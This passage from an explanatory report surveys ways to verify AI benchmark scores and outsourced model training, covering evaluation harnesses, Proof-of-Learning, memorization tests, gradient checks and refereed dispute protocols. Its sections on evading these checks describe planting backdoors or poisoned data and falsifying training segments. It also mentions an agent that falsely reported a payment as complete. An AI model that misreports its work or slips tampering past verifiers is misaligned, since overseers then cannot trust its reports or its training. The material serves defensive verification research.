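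OpenAI had found the same effect two months earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's own. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its researchers found the cause after reading the model's attempts and noticing that it spent a long time on each move and made little progress. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score roughly tripled and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

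OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it named the two settings and used public games, so others can repeat the comparison. The explanation gained support when ARC Prize, an outside organisation, found a large gain from the same two features in Astra, a newer model. OpenAI's products keep these settings on, so an independent score isn't necessarily the more accurate measure of what users will get. One case isn't enough to tell how often developers' scores exceed independent ones.

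### Joint tests by government institutes

METR and ARC Prize produced their figures by changing one element of their own tests. When separate institutes build the same test, their versions can differ in many ways at once. Members of the International Network have run several joint exercises to study these differences. The second, which Japan AISI announced alongside the third, covered evaluation across languages.

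The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one part, two agents attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages. Singapore's institute ran the main tests for everyone, so this part provides better evidence about grading than about whether separate set-ups agree. Human annotators, most of them at other institutes, marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and Seah and colleagues compared their marks with those of two judge models. One judge's marks differed from the human marks on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41%.

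Many disagreements came from unclear rules. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task. Some annotators chose pass or fail whenever they could, while others more readily marked a case "not applicable".

The other part used security tasks. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia first ran two models with a common set-up to check that their systems were consistent, and then each varied different settings. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect on success. Raising the temperature reduced one model's success but not the other's. These results are only partly reassuring, because the lack of a significant effect doesn't establish equivalence. The institutes also made small changes within a shared framework, whereas success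 nearly halved when Bjarnason and colleagues replaced the whole harness.

Institutes in Singapore and South Korea later ran the closest thing so far to a full replication, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They agreed on 12 office and customer-service scenarios, three agent models, the grading criteria and the judge model, which also played the human user. Each institute then built its own test system and ran every model ten times on every scenario. Singapore capped runs at 60 steps, and Korea at 150 messages. In Singapore's system, the agent and simulated user took turns in conversation, while in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything.

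The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for correctness and safety. Singapore excluded 17 runs that hit its limit, all in the Korean scenarios. None of Korea's runs hit Korea's limit. The last column shows Singapore's results with those 17 runs counted as failures.

| Scenarios designed by | Model | Korea's result | Singapore's result | Singapore's, with stopped runs as failures |
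|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 15.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Singapore | B | 35.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Singapore | C | 26.7% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Korea | A | 20.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 31.7% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| Korea | C | 18.3% | 19.2% | 16.7% |

Most of the paired results are close. In the Korean scenarios, much of model B's 4.7-point gap disappears once both institutes treat stopped runs the same way, and model A's results become identical. But some of the overall results are close only by coincidence. Model C's nearly match, even though it met 89.7% of the correctness criteria for the Korean scenarios in Singapore's system and 74.2% in Korea's.

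The exception is model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the results differ by 23 points, or about 2.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. Across six comparisons, chance would produce at least one gap that large about 5 or 6% of the time, so the evidence for a systematic difference is suggestive but not strong. Comparing the results within each scenario would be a more sensitive test.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the gap look bigger. Model B met 292 of 320 correctness criteria in Singapore's runs and 274 in Korea's, a difference of less than 6 percentage points. But a run that misses even one criterion counts as a failure, so the 18-criterion difference corresponded to 14 fewer successful runs for Korea.

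Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built systems, even on the same test. Part of the noise came from the simulated user, which sometimes stepped out of its role. In one run, it made up a confirmation number for a flight that the agent couldn't verify. Grading was much more consistent than in the earlier exercise. People who checked a 10% sample agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The tasks were different, but the criteria probably helped. The institutes asked factual questions, such as whether an email contained API keys (passwords for software services), instead of whether it contained anything sensitive.

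### Telling misreporting from honest disagreement

Two institutes with no reason to mislead each other differed by 23 points, so the size of a gap is weak evidence about honesty. The way disagreements split is also inconclusive. The 35-to-10 split between evaluators A and B shows a systematic difference, but this could equally come from a shorter token limit at B or from false marks at A.

When two scores differ because of an honest difference in set-up, someone can find the settings responsible and change them. For example, OpenAI changed two settings and the score changed. If B adopts every setting that A recorded and the gap closes, A's score was probably genuine. If the gap remains, A has more to explain, although the company serving the model may have changed the model between the two runs. If the parties didn't agree on a harness in advance, choosing a favourable one may be misleading,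 but it doesn't depart from the agreed run.

Different causes also leave different traces, provided that the evaluators kept more than the final score:

| Cause of the gap | What the records would show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Disagreements in both directions, on questions the model sometimes gets right | Repeat those questions several times |
| Harness or limits | Failures with a common feature, such as running out of tokens | Change that setting and run again |
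| Scoring rule | Similar answers with different marks | Apply both rules to both sets of transcripts |
| False marks | Answers that don't deserve the marks reported | Grade the transcripts again |
| False transcripts | Answers that the model rarely or never gives with the recorded settings | Repeat the questions, or check the choice of tokens |
| Unreported runs | Nothing wrong in the records that remain | Compare them with the number of runs registered |

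Item-level scores show where the evaluators disagree and whether the marks add up to the published total. Transcripts show what the model did on those questions. They must include every tool call and its result, because a model's account of what it did can be false. In one of Baek and colleagues' runs, an agent said a payment had gone through while the page still showed the payment form, and then added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. A grader that saw only the agent's final message could have marked the task as a success.

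Evaluators can use grader outputs (each mark and the judge's reasons for it) to separate differences in grading from differences in the answers. Suppose B's grader gives B's transcripts 285 marks, but A's grader gives the same transcripts 305. Grading then accounts for 20 questions of the 25-question gap between the evaluators, and differences in the model's answers account for the other five.

The same records can expose false marks. If someone runs A's transcripts through A's recorded grader again, a few marks will change because judge models are not perfectly consistent, but the changes should go both ways. If 20 marks change and all the original marks had favoured A's reported score, chance is a very poor explanation, since 20 coin tosses all land on a given side about once in a million tries. The regrading should use the same judge and prompt as A did. Seah and colleagues found that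 judge models were usually more lenient than people, so regrading by hand would lower many honest scores too.

A careful cheat would invent transcripts to match its marks. B can test for this by taking the 35 questions that only A marked right and running each one ten times with A's recorded settings. If the model succeeds on many of them, A's results are plausible. If it fails in all 350 runs, its success rate on those questions is probably below 1%. Even at 1%, A would have got about two right answers by luck on the 215 questions that B's run got wrong, but A claimed 35. Someone with the model's weights could also check the tokens in A's transcripts directly.

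The Network already asks evaluators to keep most of what these checks require:

- full logs of the tested model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment
- separate logs of the judge model's assessments
- the model version, its provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all settings
- labels that show whether each run was for debugging, tuning or the final result

The guidance is meant to help honest evaluators find mistakes, but a dishonest evaluator could rewrite its logs later unless it had committed to them along with its score.

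Omission is harder to detect, because a missing run or an unpublished report leaves no transcript to check. Registering runs in advance addresses only missing runs. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a report could go unpublished. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. To guard against blocked reports, the parties can agree before testing that the evaluator will publish its score whatever the result.

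## Checking a training run by repeating it

The client with two fine-tuned files might want to know whether a company's reported run produced the file it sent. A verifier would have to repeat some of the training to check this, unless the company can supply a cryptographic proof, which is still too slow for most large models. If the client instead wants to know whether fine-tuning on its letters reliably improves a model, the companies can train with different seeds and the client can compare the quality of the resulting models statistically.

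Neither check can replace the other, because a company can follow the agreed run exactly and get a good model through a lucky seed, and a model can score well even if someone tampered with its training. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered the training of an image classifier to change its answers on ten chosen images. All ten answers changed, but the model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

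### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, set out the basic method for checking that a run produced a given set of weights. They had two uses in mind: settling who trained a model that several parties claim, and checking the work of untrusted machines that share a training job. The method works as follows:

1. During training, the prover saves the weights every k steps. It also records which examples it used at each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.
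2. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it with a timestamp. This stops anyone else from copying the record and claiming to have published it first.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the prover says they were random, the verifier tests whether each layer's weights fit the claimed distribution. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
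4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next. In each epoch (one pass over the training data), it selects the few segments with the largest movement.
5. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment, repeats the k steps and measures the distance between its result and the prover's next checkpoint.
6. It rejects the record if any distance exceeds a threshold.

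Without the third step, a thief could train a stolen model a little further and claim to have begun from a lucky random start. The test in that step is sensitive to even brief training. On average, ResNet-20, a small image classifier, failed it after seven training steps, and the larger ResNet-50 failed after one.

The threshold must be larger than the error from repeating an honest segment, but smaller than the distance between two models that different parties trained from scratch. Jia and colleagues express errors as a fraction of that distance. For ResNet-20, the largest error from repeating a single step was 0.001. Repeating the whole run of 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and data order, gave an error of 0.955. The verifier's model was almost as far from the prover's as an unrelated model would have been, so comparing final weights would not have shown whether the prover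 had trained the model as claimed.

PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the whole-run error to 0.569 but lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and they didn't help with ResNet-50. The verifier therefore has to check short segments, each starting from the prover's checkpoint, unless the parties use fully repeatable arithmetic.

Jia and colleagues found that saving one checkpoint per epoch, which many developers do anyway, kept the error well below 1. But each epoch is then a single segment, so a verifier that checks one segment per epoch has to repeat the entire run. For the verifier to check one segment per epoch by repeating only 10% of the steps, the developer has to save ten checkpoints per epoch, which takes ten times the storage.

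Checking a small share of the steps doesn't keep the data private either. Each epoch uses all the data in a new order, so a verifier that repeats 10% of the steps in each of 200 epochs will see practically every example. Jia and colleagues assume that the prover can trust the verifier with the data.

They also count a forgery as successful only if it takes less computing than the original training. This definition suits a dispute over ownership, but a company that plants a backdoor may be willing to use as much computing as the original training, or more.

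### What memorization tests add

Later researchers showed that forged records could pass early versions of Proof-of-Learning. Choi and colleagues responded with Proof-of-Training-Data, which aims to verify a model's training data as well as the computation, even against a prover with extra computing power. It combines their rule for deriving the starting weights and data order from a hash of the dataset with a low-compute test that a verifier can apply to every segment, whereas Proof-of-Learning repeats only a few.

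The test works because a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure memorization of an example as the model's average loss on held-out examples minus its loss on that example. If the held-out average is 3.2 and the loss on one of the client's letters is 3.0, the memorization is 0.2. In their experiments, average memorization of a segment's data peaked at the first checkpoint after the segment and then faded. A verifier can therefore run the reported data through the neighbouring checkpoints and check whether memorization peaks at the checkpoint expected from the record.

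This requires running the model but not training it. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

Choi and colleagues' main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They also found the effect in Pythia, a family of public models whose developers released the exact order of the training data. The effect became clearer as the models grew from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. It was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

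They then simulated several kinds of false record:

- **Invented checkpoints.** They trained a model up to the fifth checkpoint and filled in the rest by blending its weights with the final ones. The loss on held-out data looked normal, but the memorization peaks were missing.
- **Two runs joined together.** The weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no lasting memory of the data from before it.
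- **Skipped data.** The researchers left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data. The test distinguished even the smallest omission from honest training.
- **Added data.** Memorization tests can't detect this, because the verifier doesn't know which extra examples to test. But adding 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% of computer code, made the weights move noticeably further in that segment.

To estimate how much data the prover skipped, the verifier measures how much the model's memorization of each held-out example rose during the segment, and finds the level that 10% of these examples fall below. Few of the reported training examples should fall below that level if the model trained on them. If 6% of them do, the prover skipped at most about 6/10, or 60%, of the data. This is an upper limit, so a high figure doesn't prove that any data is missing, and the verifier has to retrain the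 segment to find out.

When the verifier retrains a segment, it divides the error by the distance the weights moved during that segment. An error of 2 is minor if the weights moved by 100 and serious if they moved by 3.

Choi and colleagues don't claim that their protocol catches every forgery. It can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and small direct changes to the weights. Either could be enough to insert a backdoor, so a client worried about backdoors needs a closer check of individual steps.

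### Checking fine-tuning in blocks

A client that fine-tunes a commercial model usually doesn't receive the weights, so it can't repeat any of the training itself. Jin and colleagues designed their system, AFTUNE, for this case. It checks training with the same kind of secure hardware it uses for inference, and the hardware reports only whether the results match. The hardware can't hold a whole large model, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks by layer as well as by step. A block might cover four neighbouring layers over eight steps.

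The provider records the activations and gradients that enter and leave the block's layers at each step, and the block's weights and optimizer state at its start and end. It sends hashes of this data to the client. To check a block, the secure hardware confirms the hashes, repeats the computation and accepts small differences. Neighbouring blocks share one record of the values that pass between them, so a provider that falsifies one block's output must also use the false values as the next block's input.

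Jin and colleagues timed the fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, on 2,048 examples. The training took 115 seconds without recording.

| Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| 4 layers, 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

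The extra training time is modest, but checking one block of the largest size takes longer than the original training because the secure hardware runs on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. Several machines can check blocks in parallel, but a client will rarely want to pay to check them all. Storage could also be a problem for large jobs. At 206 GB per 2,048 examples, fine-tuning on 100,000 examples would produce about 10 TB of records. The provider can save fewer checkpoints, but must then rebuild any missing ones bit for bit when the client asks for them.

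Jin and colleagues used a sampling formula to calculate how often random checks would catch different kinds of cheating in Llama-3.1-8B. If the provider skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would catch it 87% of the time. If it altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of all blocks would catch it only 50% of the time. The formula assumes that repeating a false block always exposes it, as it did in their tests of tampering with weights.

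### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su and colleagues' system, OVIG, uses gradients to distinguish tampering from rounding. A gradient measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Su and colleagues argue that operations such as clipping, which limits the size of an update, can shrink the trace that tampering leaves in the weights. A single distance between the two runs' weights can also hide a large change to a few weights among millions of small differences.

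The check works as follows:

1. Before training, the client or its agent runs a few honest intervals on several types of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ. It publishes these differences, multiplied by three for safety, as the boundary.
2. The provider trains, saves the trainable weights at regular intervals and commits to them with a Merkle tree.
3. A random draw selects some of the intervals.
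4. Each member of a committee repeats the selected intervals. At the end of each one, the member computes two gradients on the same batch of data, one with its own weights and one with the provider's.
5. The member sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and compares them with the boundary at 23 points or so, from the smallest differences to the largest. The interval fails if any point exceeds the boundary.

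The method needs an honest majority on the committee. The client also has to calibrate the boundary honestly, since honest providers would fail the check if the boundary were too tight.

Su and colleagues calibrated the boundary on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one from AMD. They used four models: Qwen3-4B, the image classifier ResNet-152, the text classifier BERT-large and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5. In most of the tests they trained only a small part of each model, such as 25 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion weights. Even without the threefold safety margin, the boundary rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps.

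With the margin, they reused boundaries after changing the dataset, the GPU or other settings. The false-alarm rate per interval averaged 0.055%, but it reached 1.1% when they applied a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems to a set of general instructions. In an audit of 25 intervals, an honest provider would fail at least one about 1.4% of the time at the average rate and 24% at the highest. A client therefore has to calibrate on data like its own, especially if one failure costs the provider its payment.

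To test detection, Su and colleagues tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals. They dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, trained at 16 bits instead of 32, or altered the input. The check caught every case and flagged none of the intervals they had left alone.

In a harder test, the attacker knew the boundary and pushed each update as far as it could without crossing it. It tried to change 100 of Qwen3-4B's predictions, chosen from among the easiest to change. It changed 86 when nobody was checking and none when it had to stay within the boundary. Under that limit, the typical attack got about 1/70,000 of the way to changing a prediction in 100 steps. If its effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would get it a seventh of the way, though a different attack might do better.

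Su and colleagues ran the same attack against a check based on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning. When the verifier compared every step, this check stopped every attempt on Qwen3-4B, but 2% of attempts succeeded on BERT-large and 60% on ResNet-152. With intervals of 2,000 steps between comparisons, the attacker changed all of its Qwen3-4B targets, while OVIG still stopped every attempt. Choi and colleagues' memorization test didn't limit the attack at all. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Proof-of-Training-Data, because Su and colleagues tested its memorization score without the retraining meant to accompany it. But the result confirms that the score alone can't detect small, deliberate changes.

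Su and colleagues estimate that OVIG adds 14.3% to the compute for a run of a million steps, with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and a five-member committee that audits 5% of the intervals. The estimate excludes calibration and looks low, since five members who each repeat 5% of the steps would repeat 25% in total. The checkpoints take up only about 50 GB because the run trains just 25 million weights. Saving all 4 billion weights just as often would take about 8 TB.

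### Choosing which segments to repeat

Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments, of which ten are false, and the verifier can afford to repeat 50. If it picks them at random, each false segment has a 95% chance of escaping. The chance that all ten escape is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the verifier finds at least one false segment about 40% of the time. The result depends heavily on how much of the run is false:

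| False segments in 1,000 | Chance that 50 random checks find one | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 |
| 10 | 40% | 258 |
| 100 | Over 99% | 29 |

Random checks are therefore effective against a company that skips a tenth of the work to save money, but they offer little protection against one that needs to falsify only a single segment.

Choosing suspicious segments can work much better. If a test that takes little compute ranks even one of the ten false segments among the 50 most suspicious, repeating those 50 is certain to expose the prover. This works if cheating leaves a mark that the test can detect, and if the prover can't remove the mark without doing roughly the work it wanted to avoid. Memorization is a promising mark for detecting skipped data, because the obvious way to make a model memorize examples is to train on them.

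Proof-of-Learning uses the size of the weight changes, which is easier to manipulate. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that a prover who knows a fixed rule for flagging suspicious segments can design its false segments to avoid being flagged. If none of the ten false segments rank in the top 50, the verifier's chance of finding one falls from 40% to zero. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it.

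Zhao and colleagues instead assign the random seeds in advance and choose at random which segments to check. They aim to make cheating unprofitable, and a prover that falsifies more of the run is more likely to be caught. They suggest that fixed seeds remove the need for a large tolerance, but seeds don't control rounding, so some tolerance is still needed.

A verifier can combine both approaches by using 25 checks on the most suspicious segments and 25 on random ones. The random checks alone have a 22% chance of finding at least one of the ten false segments, however well the prover has predicted the other 25 checks.

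The client can also choose segments according to the attack it fears. Poisoned training examples, for instance, have to enter the model through its first layers. Jin and colleagues calculated that if a provider poisoned 10% of the examples, randomly checking 20% of all blocks would detect the poisoning 36% of the time. Checking only 10% of all blocks, but choosing them from those that receive the input, would detect it 98% of the time. Only about one block in eight receives the input, so these checks cover most of them.

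But if the provider knows that the client checks only the input, it can tamper with later layers instead. Jin and colleagues therefore advise clients to wait until training has finished and the provider has sent all its hashes before checking. If the client checks during training, the provider can see when the secure hardware is running and may work out which blocks the client prefers to check.

### Comparing runs with different seeds

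To check whether another seed would give an equally good model, the client has to compare something that should be similar across seeds, such as the quality of the models or the amount of training they needed. Repeating segments can't show this, and neither can comparing the models' weights, because even honest runs with different seeds end with very different weights.

MLPerf Training, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software, checks runs by the amount of training they use. Companies measure how long their systems take to train a model to a set level of quality. In the Closed division, which is meant for comparing systems, they must use a method equivalent to a reference version. A system can finish sooner by processing each epoch (one pass through the training data) faster, which is what the test is meant to measure. It can also finish sooner by needing fewer epochs, which may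 come from luck or an undeclared change to the training method.

To reduce the effect of luck, each company repeats the training several times. According to *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, drops the fastest and slowest times and averages the rest. The averages still vary by roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others. According to Dell Technologies, MLPerf version 3.0 required five runs for image classification, 40 for medical image segmentation and three for a large language model. With three runs, dropping the fastest and slowest leaves only one. Dell says the number of runs required depends on how much results vary, how much a run costs and how likely it is to reach the target.

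MLPerf also uses reference convergence points, which record how many epochs the reference version needs to reach the target. Software checks each submission against them to make sure it doesn't converge faster than the reference.

Suppose 20 reference runs need 40 epochs on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and a company's five runs average 37 with the same standard deviation. The standard error of the difference is 2 × √(1/20 + 1/5), or 1 epoch. The company's average is 3 standard errors lower, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Chance could easily explain an average of 39 epochs, which is only 1 standard error lower.

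A faster result may come from a mistake in the company's settings or a better way to train, rather than from dishonesty. MLCommons says it adjusts results that took fewer epochs than the reference with the same settings, except in its tests for scientific supercomputers. If the company's system took 37 minutes for 37 epochs, its adjusted time would be 40 minutes. The adjustment removes the advantage without anyone having to establish the cause.

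The comparison can reveal a change that makes training converge faster, such as an undeclared setting or easier data. It can't show which change the company made, and it has several blind spots:

- It looks only for runs that are too fast, so a fault that slows learning won't trigger it.
- A change that leaves the number of epochs alone, such as a backdoor, will pass.
- A company that invents a plausible number of epochs will also pass, unless someone checks its records.

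The client can compare quality in a similar way. It asks each company to train several models with different seeds, scores them all and tests whether the companies' average scores agree within a margin set in advance. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With one model from each company, the difference between the companies' scores has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. With five models from each, the standard error of the difference in averages falls to 0.95 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence that the companies' methods differ.

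A test with 10,000 questions can measure precisely how two particular models differ, but finding out how much of the difference came from their seeds requires training more models. Fine-tuning a small model five times may be affordable. For the largest models, even a second full run may cost too much, so a verifier may be able to confirm that the reported run took place, but not whether another seed would have given the same result.

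## Finding which of two disagreeing runs is wrong

Suppose the client now specifies everything it left open the first time, so both companies use the same seed, the same data order and software that rounds identically on every chip. If they still send back different files, at least one file must be wrong. The client can't retrain the model to check, but it can find out which is wrong without doing so.

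Both companies started from the same weights. If they ended with different ones, there must be a first step that they entered in the same state and left in different states. A referee can find out who got it wrong by repeating only that step, however long the run was. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum gave a procedure for finding the step in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). The referee compares hashes of the two parties' states halfway through the run, then halfway through the half that contains the first disagreement, and so on. Each round halves the number of steps left to search, so a run of 8,000 steps needs 13 rounds. For the 2013 version, *Refereed delegation of computation*, they built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and found it practical on commercial cloud servers.

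AI training is harder to referee than an ordinary program because a single training step can change billions of numbers, rather than a few bytes. The client may not have a machine that can repeat even one such step. Verde therefore searches first for the training step where the two runs diverge, and then for the operation within that step where they diverge.

### Finding the training step

The companies could hash the state of their runs after every step and send the referee the full list. Arun and colleagues found that hashing the state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so 8,000 hashes would take about 33 hours. In Verde, the companies save only occasional checkpoints during training, and later produce more closely spaced ones for the stretch in dispute.

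Here is how the search goes for 8,000 steps and 20 checkpoints per round, if one company departs from the specification at step 5,127:

| Round | Steps each company reruns | Hashes it sends | What the referee finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, since it saved these checkpoints during training | Every 400 steps | Same at 4,800, different at 5,200 |
| 2 | 400, starting from step 4,800 | Every 20 steps | Same at 5,120, different at 5,140 |
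| 3 | 20, starting from step 5,120 | Every step | Same at 5,126, different at 5,127 |

Each company reruns about 420 steps, or 5.25% of the training. If the training took ten days, the search takes each of them roughly half a day of computing. With N checkpoints per round, the share of training rerun is 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …, so 100 checkpoints per round would reduce it to about 1%.

The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 32 GB at 32-bit precision, so storing 20 checkpoints takes 640 GB and storing 100 takes 3.2 TB. Including the state of Adam, a common optimizer, triples these figures. Canetti and colleagues halved the interval each time, but Arun and colleagues send a whole batch of hashes at once, which is more efficient because hashes are so short.

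Sending invented hashes instead of rerunning anything wouldn't help a dishonest company. Its list has to start with a hash that both companies accept and end with the one it has already reported. Somewhere in between, the list must depart from the honest company's, and the referee checks the point where it does.

### Finding the operation

To judge step 5,127, the referee could download the checkpoint and rerun the step, but that would require many gigabytes of data and a machine that can train the model. Verde avoids this by splitting the step into operations, such as single matrix multiplications. The operations form a graph, in which the output of one becomes the input of others. The graph covers the whole step, including the backward pass and the updates to the weights and optimizer.

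Each company writes a record of every operation, which contains:

- the operation and its settings
- where its inputs come from and where its outputs go
- a hash of each input
- a hash of each output

The companies hash these records and send the hashes to the referee in an agreed order. The referee finds the first place where the two lists differ and asks both companies to reveal that record. What it does next depends on which part of the record differs:

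1. **Graph structure.** The companies name different operations or connect them differently. The referee knows which model the client specified, so it can see whose record is right.
2. **Inputs.** The companies claim to have used different numbers. If the numbers are weights, each company has to prove with a Merkle tree that its version belongs to the checkpoint they both accepted at step 5,126, and only one can. If the numbers came from an earlier operation, the referee looks them up in that operation's record, on which the companies agree. If they are training data, it can consult the client's copy.
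3. **Outputs.** The companies agree on the operation and its inputs but report different results. The referee obtains the inputs, checks them against the agreed hashes and carries out the operation itself.

Only the third case requires the referee to repeat any of the model's arithmetic. A company that skipped an operation could leave it out of the record, but the referee would then see that the graph is wrong. Or the company could list the operation with a made-up output, which the referee would detect by recomputing the operation.

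Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. In a summary for their company, Gensyn, they suggest that the referee could be a jury or a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Using a smart contract needs more work, because Ethereum's virtual machine has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

A cheating company could report a false hash for the state after step 5,127 in the first search, then present correct records for that step in the second so that the referee finds nothing wrong. Verde prevents this by making each checkpoint hash the root of a Merkle tree built from the operation records of the step that produced the checkpoint. In the second search, the referee rebuilds the root from the company's list and compares it with the hash from the first. Correct records would produce the correct root, which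 wouldn't match the false hash the company reported.

### What the guarantee covers

If at least one party carried out the agreed computation correctly, the referee will accept its output and prove that every party with a different output was wrong. Even if nine of ten companies each reported a different false result, the referee would still accept the tenth company's correct one.

The guarantee requires honest runs to match bit for bit, which is why Verde comes with RepOps. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) identifies the same requirement for such disputes in general. If two honest companies used chips that round differently, their runs might diverge at the first step. The referee's result could then match at most one of them, so the referee would wrongly rule against at least one honest company.

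If nobody is honest, the referee can follow the procedure correctly and still accept a false result. Suppose company A departs from the specification at step 1,000 and company B at step 3,000. Their records first differ at step 1,000, where B is still correct. The referee exposes A and accepts B's false file without checking step 3,000.

Collusion is worse for the client, because the search never starts if A and B return the same false file. To catch this, someone outside the group has to repeat the work. *Game of Coding* (2026) describes systems that rely on such outsiders and treat a result as correct unless a challenger disputes it. A client with one provider can use these systems too, but they protect the client only if an honest challenger is checking.

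### Majority votes and trusted auditors

The client could avoid this procedure by hiring three companies and accepting any result that two of them report, or by asking a trusted auditor to repeat the entire run.

| Approach | Full runs | Who has to be honest | Largest computation for whoever decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | Two of the three companies | Comparing hashes |
| Trusted auditor | 1, plus 1 if the client requests an audit | The auditor | The whole run |
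| Refereed delegation | 2, plus about 5% each in a dispute | One of the two companies | One operation |

Voting is simple, but it requires an extra run and a stronger assumption. Using an auditor adds little computation if the client rarely suspects a problem, since most jobs then run only once. But it is hard to find an auditor that both sides trust and that has enough computing power.

Srivastava and colleagues reduce the need for trust by having a judge settle disagreements between the company that trained a model and its auditor. The auditor, which could be a non-profit or a rival provider, repeats the training. If its result differs, the two search for the first checkpoint at which they disagree. The judge then needs to repeat only the short stretch of training before that checkpoint, such as one epoch, and can penalise either the company for incorrect training or the auditor for a false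 alarm.

A vote can also work without exact matches. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025), one company does the training, and the client has several others repeat randomly chosen stretches of it. The client then measures how differently the resulting models behave. Honestly trained models should behave similarly, so one with a backdoor should stand out. In tests where half of the companies planted backdoors, the method identified 99.6% of them.

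The method doesn't need an honest majority because the cheats differed from one another as well as from the honest companies. If the dishonest half had all planted the same backdoor, there would have been two equal clusters and no way to tell which was honest. Su and colleagues, who propose a rival method, report that a carefully limited attack got past the method described here in at least one of their settings.

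### Settling disputes within a tolerance

Many providers won't accept the slower arithmetic that exact matching requires. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, keep the search for the first disagreement but allow for rounding differences. Before any job starts, the model's owner runs sample inputs on several types of GPU and measures how far the outputs of each operation vary between them. It triples these differences for safety and publishes them as thresholds. If a challenger disputes an answer from the model, the procedure is as follows:

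1. The provider divides the model's operations into consecutive groups and commits to the inputs and outputs of each group.
2. The challenger reruns the groups and names the first one whose outputs differ from its own by more than the thresholds. It thereby accepts everything before that group.
3. The two repeat this within the chosen group until they reach a single operation whose inputs they both accept.
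4. The challenger computes roughly the largest error that rounding could cause in that operation. If the provider's output is further off than this, the provider loses.
5. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output is within the published thresholds.

Yao and colleagues tested models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations. With two groups per round, the search took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.4 to 1.2 times as much computing as a single pass through the model.

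The committee is necessary because the calculated limit on rounding error is loose. In language models, it was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the differences between real GPUs. An attacker that stayed within this limit could change Qwen3-8B's next token to a chosen one in up to 2.4% of attempts, but it never succeeded when it had to stay within the published thresholds. Honest runs on 1,000 inputs caused no disputes, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%.

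The tolerance therefore weakens the guarantee. Verde needs one honest party, but TAO also needs an honest majority on the committee whenever the deviation is small enough to be mistaken for rounding error. This may be acceptable, since each committee member runs only one operation.

These tests used 32-bit arithmetic, and it is less clear how well the method works in other settings. Jin and colleagues found that harmful changes in bfloat16 can be as small as honest errors, so thresholds might not separate the two. Honest rounding errors can also change which token the model picks, so Yao and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance on a rule for breaking near-ties.

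They also describe an extension to training, which they haven't tested. The parties would first search for the disputed step, as in Verde. Because differences between honest runs grow during training, the challenger would have to restart from the provider's checkpoints, as Su and colleagues' committee does.

Disputes about evaluations may suit a looser version of refereeing. *Refereed Learning* (2025) shows that a judge can assess the quality of models more accurately and with fewer resources with the help of two competing provers, one of which is honest. The provers may have more computing power than the judge, better access to the right answers or more knowledge of the models.

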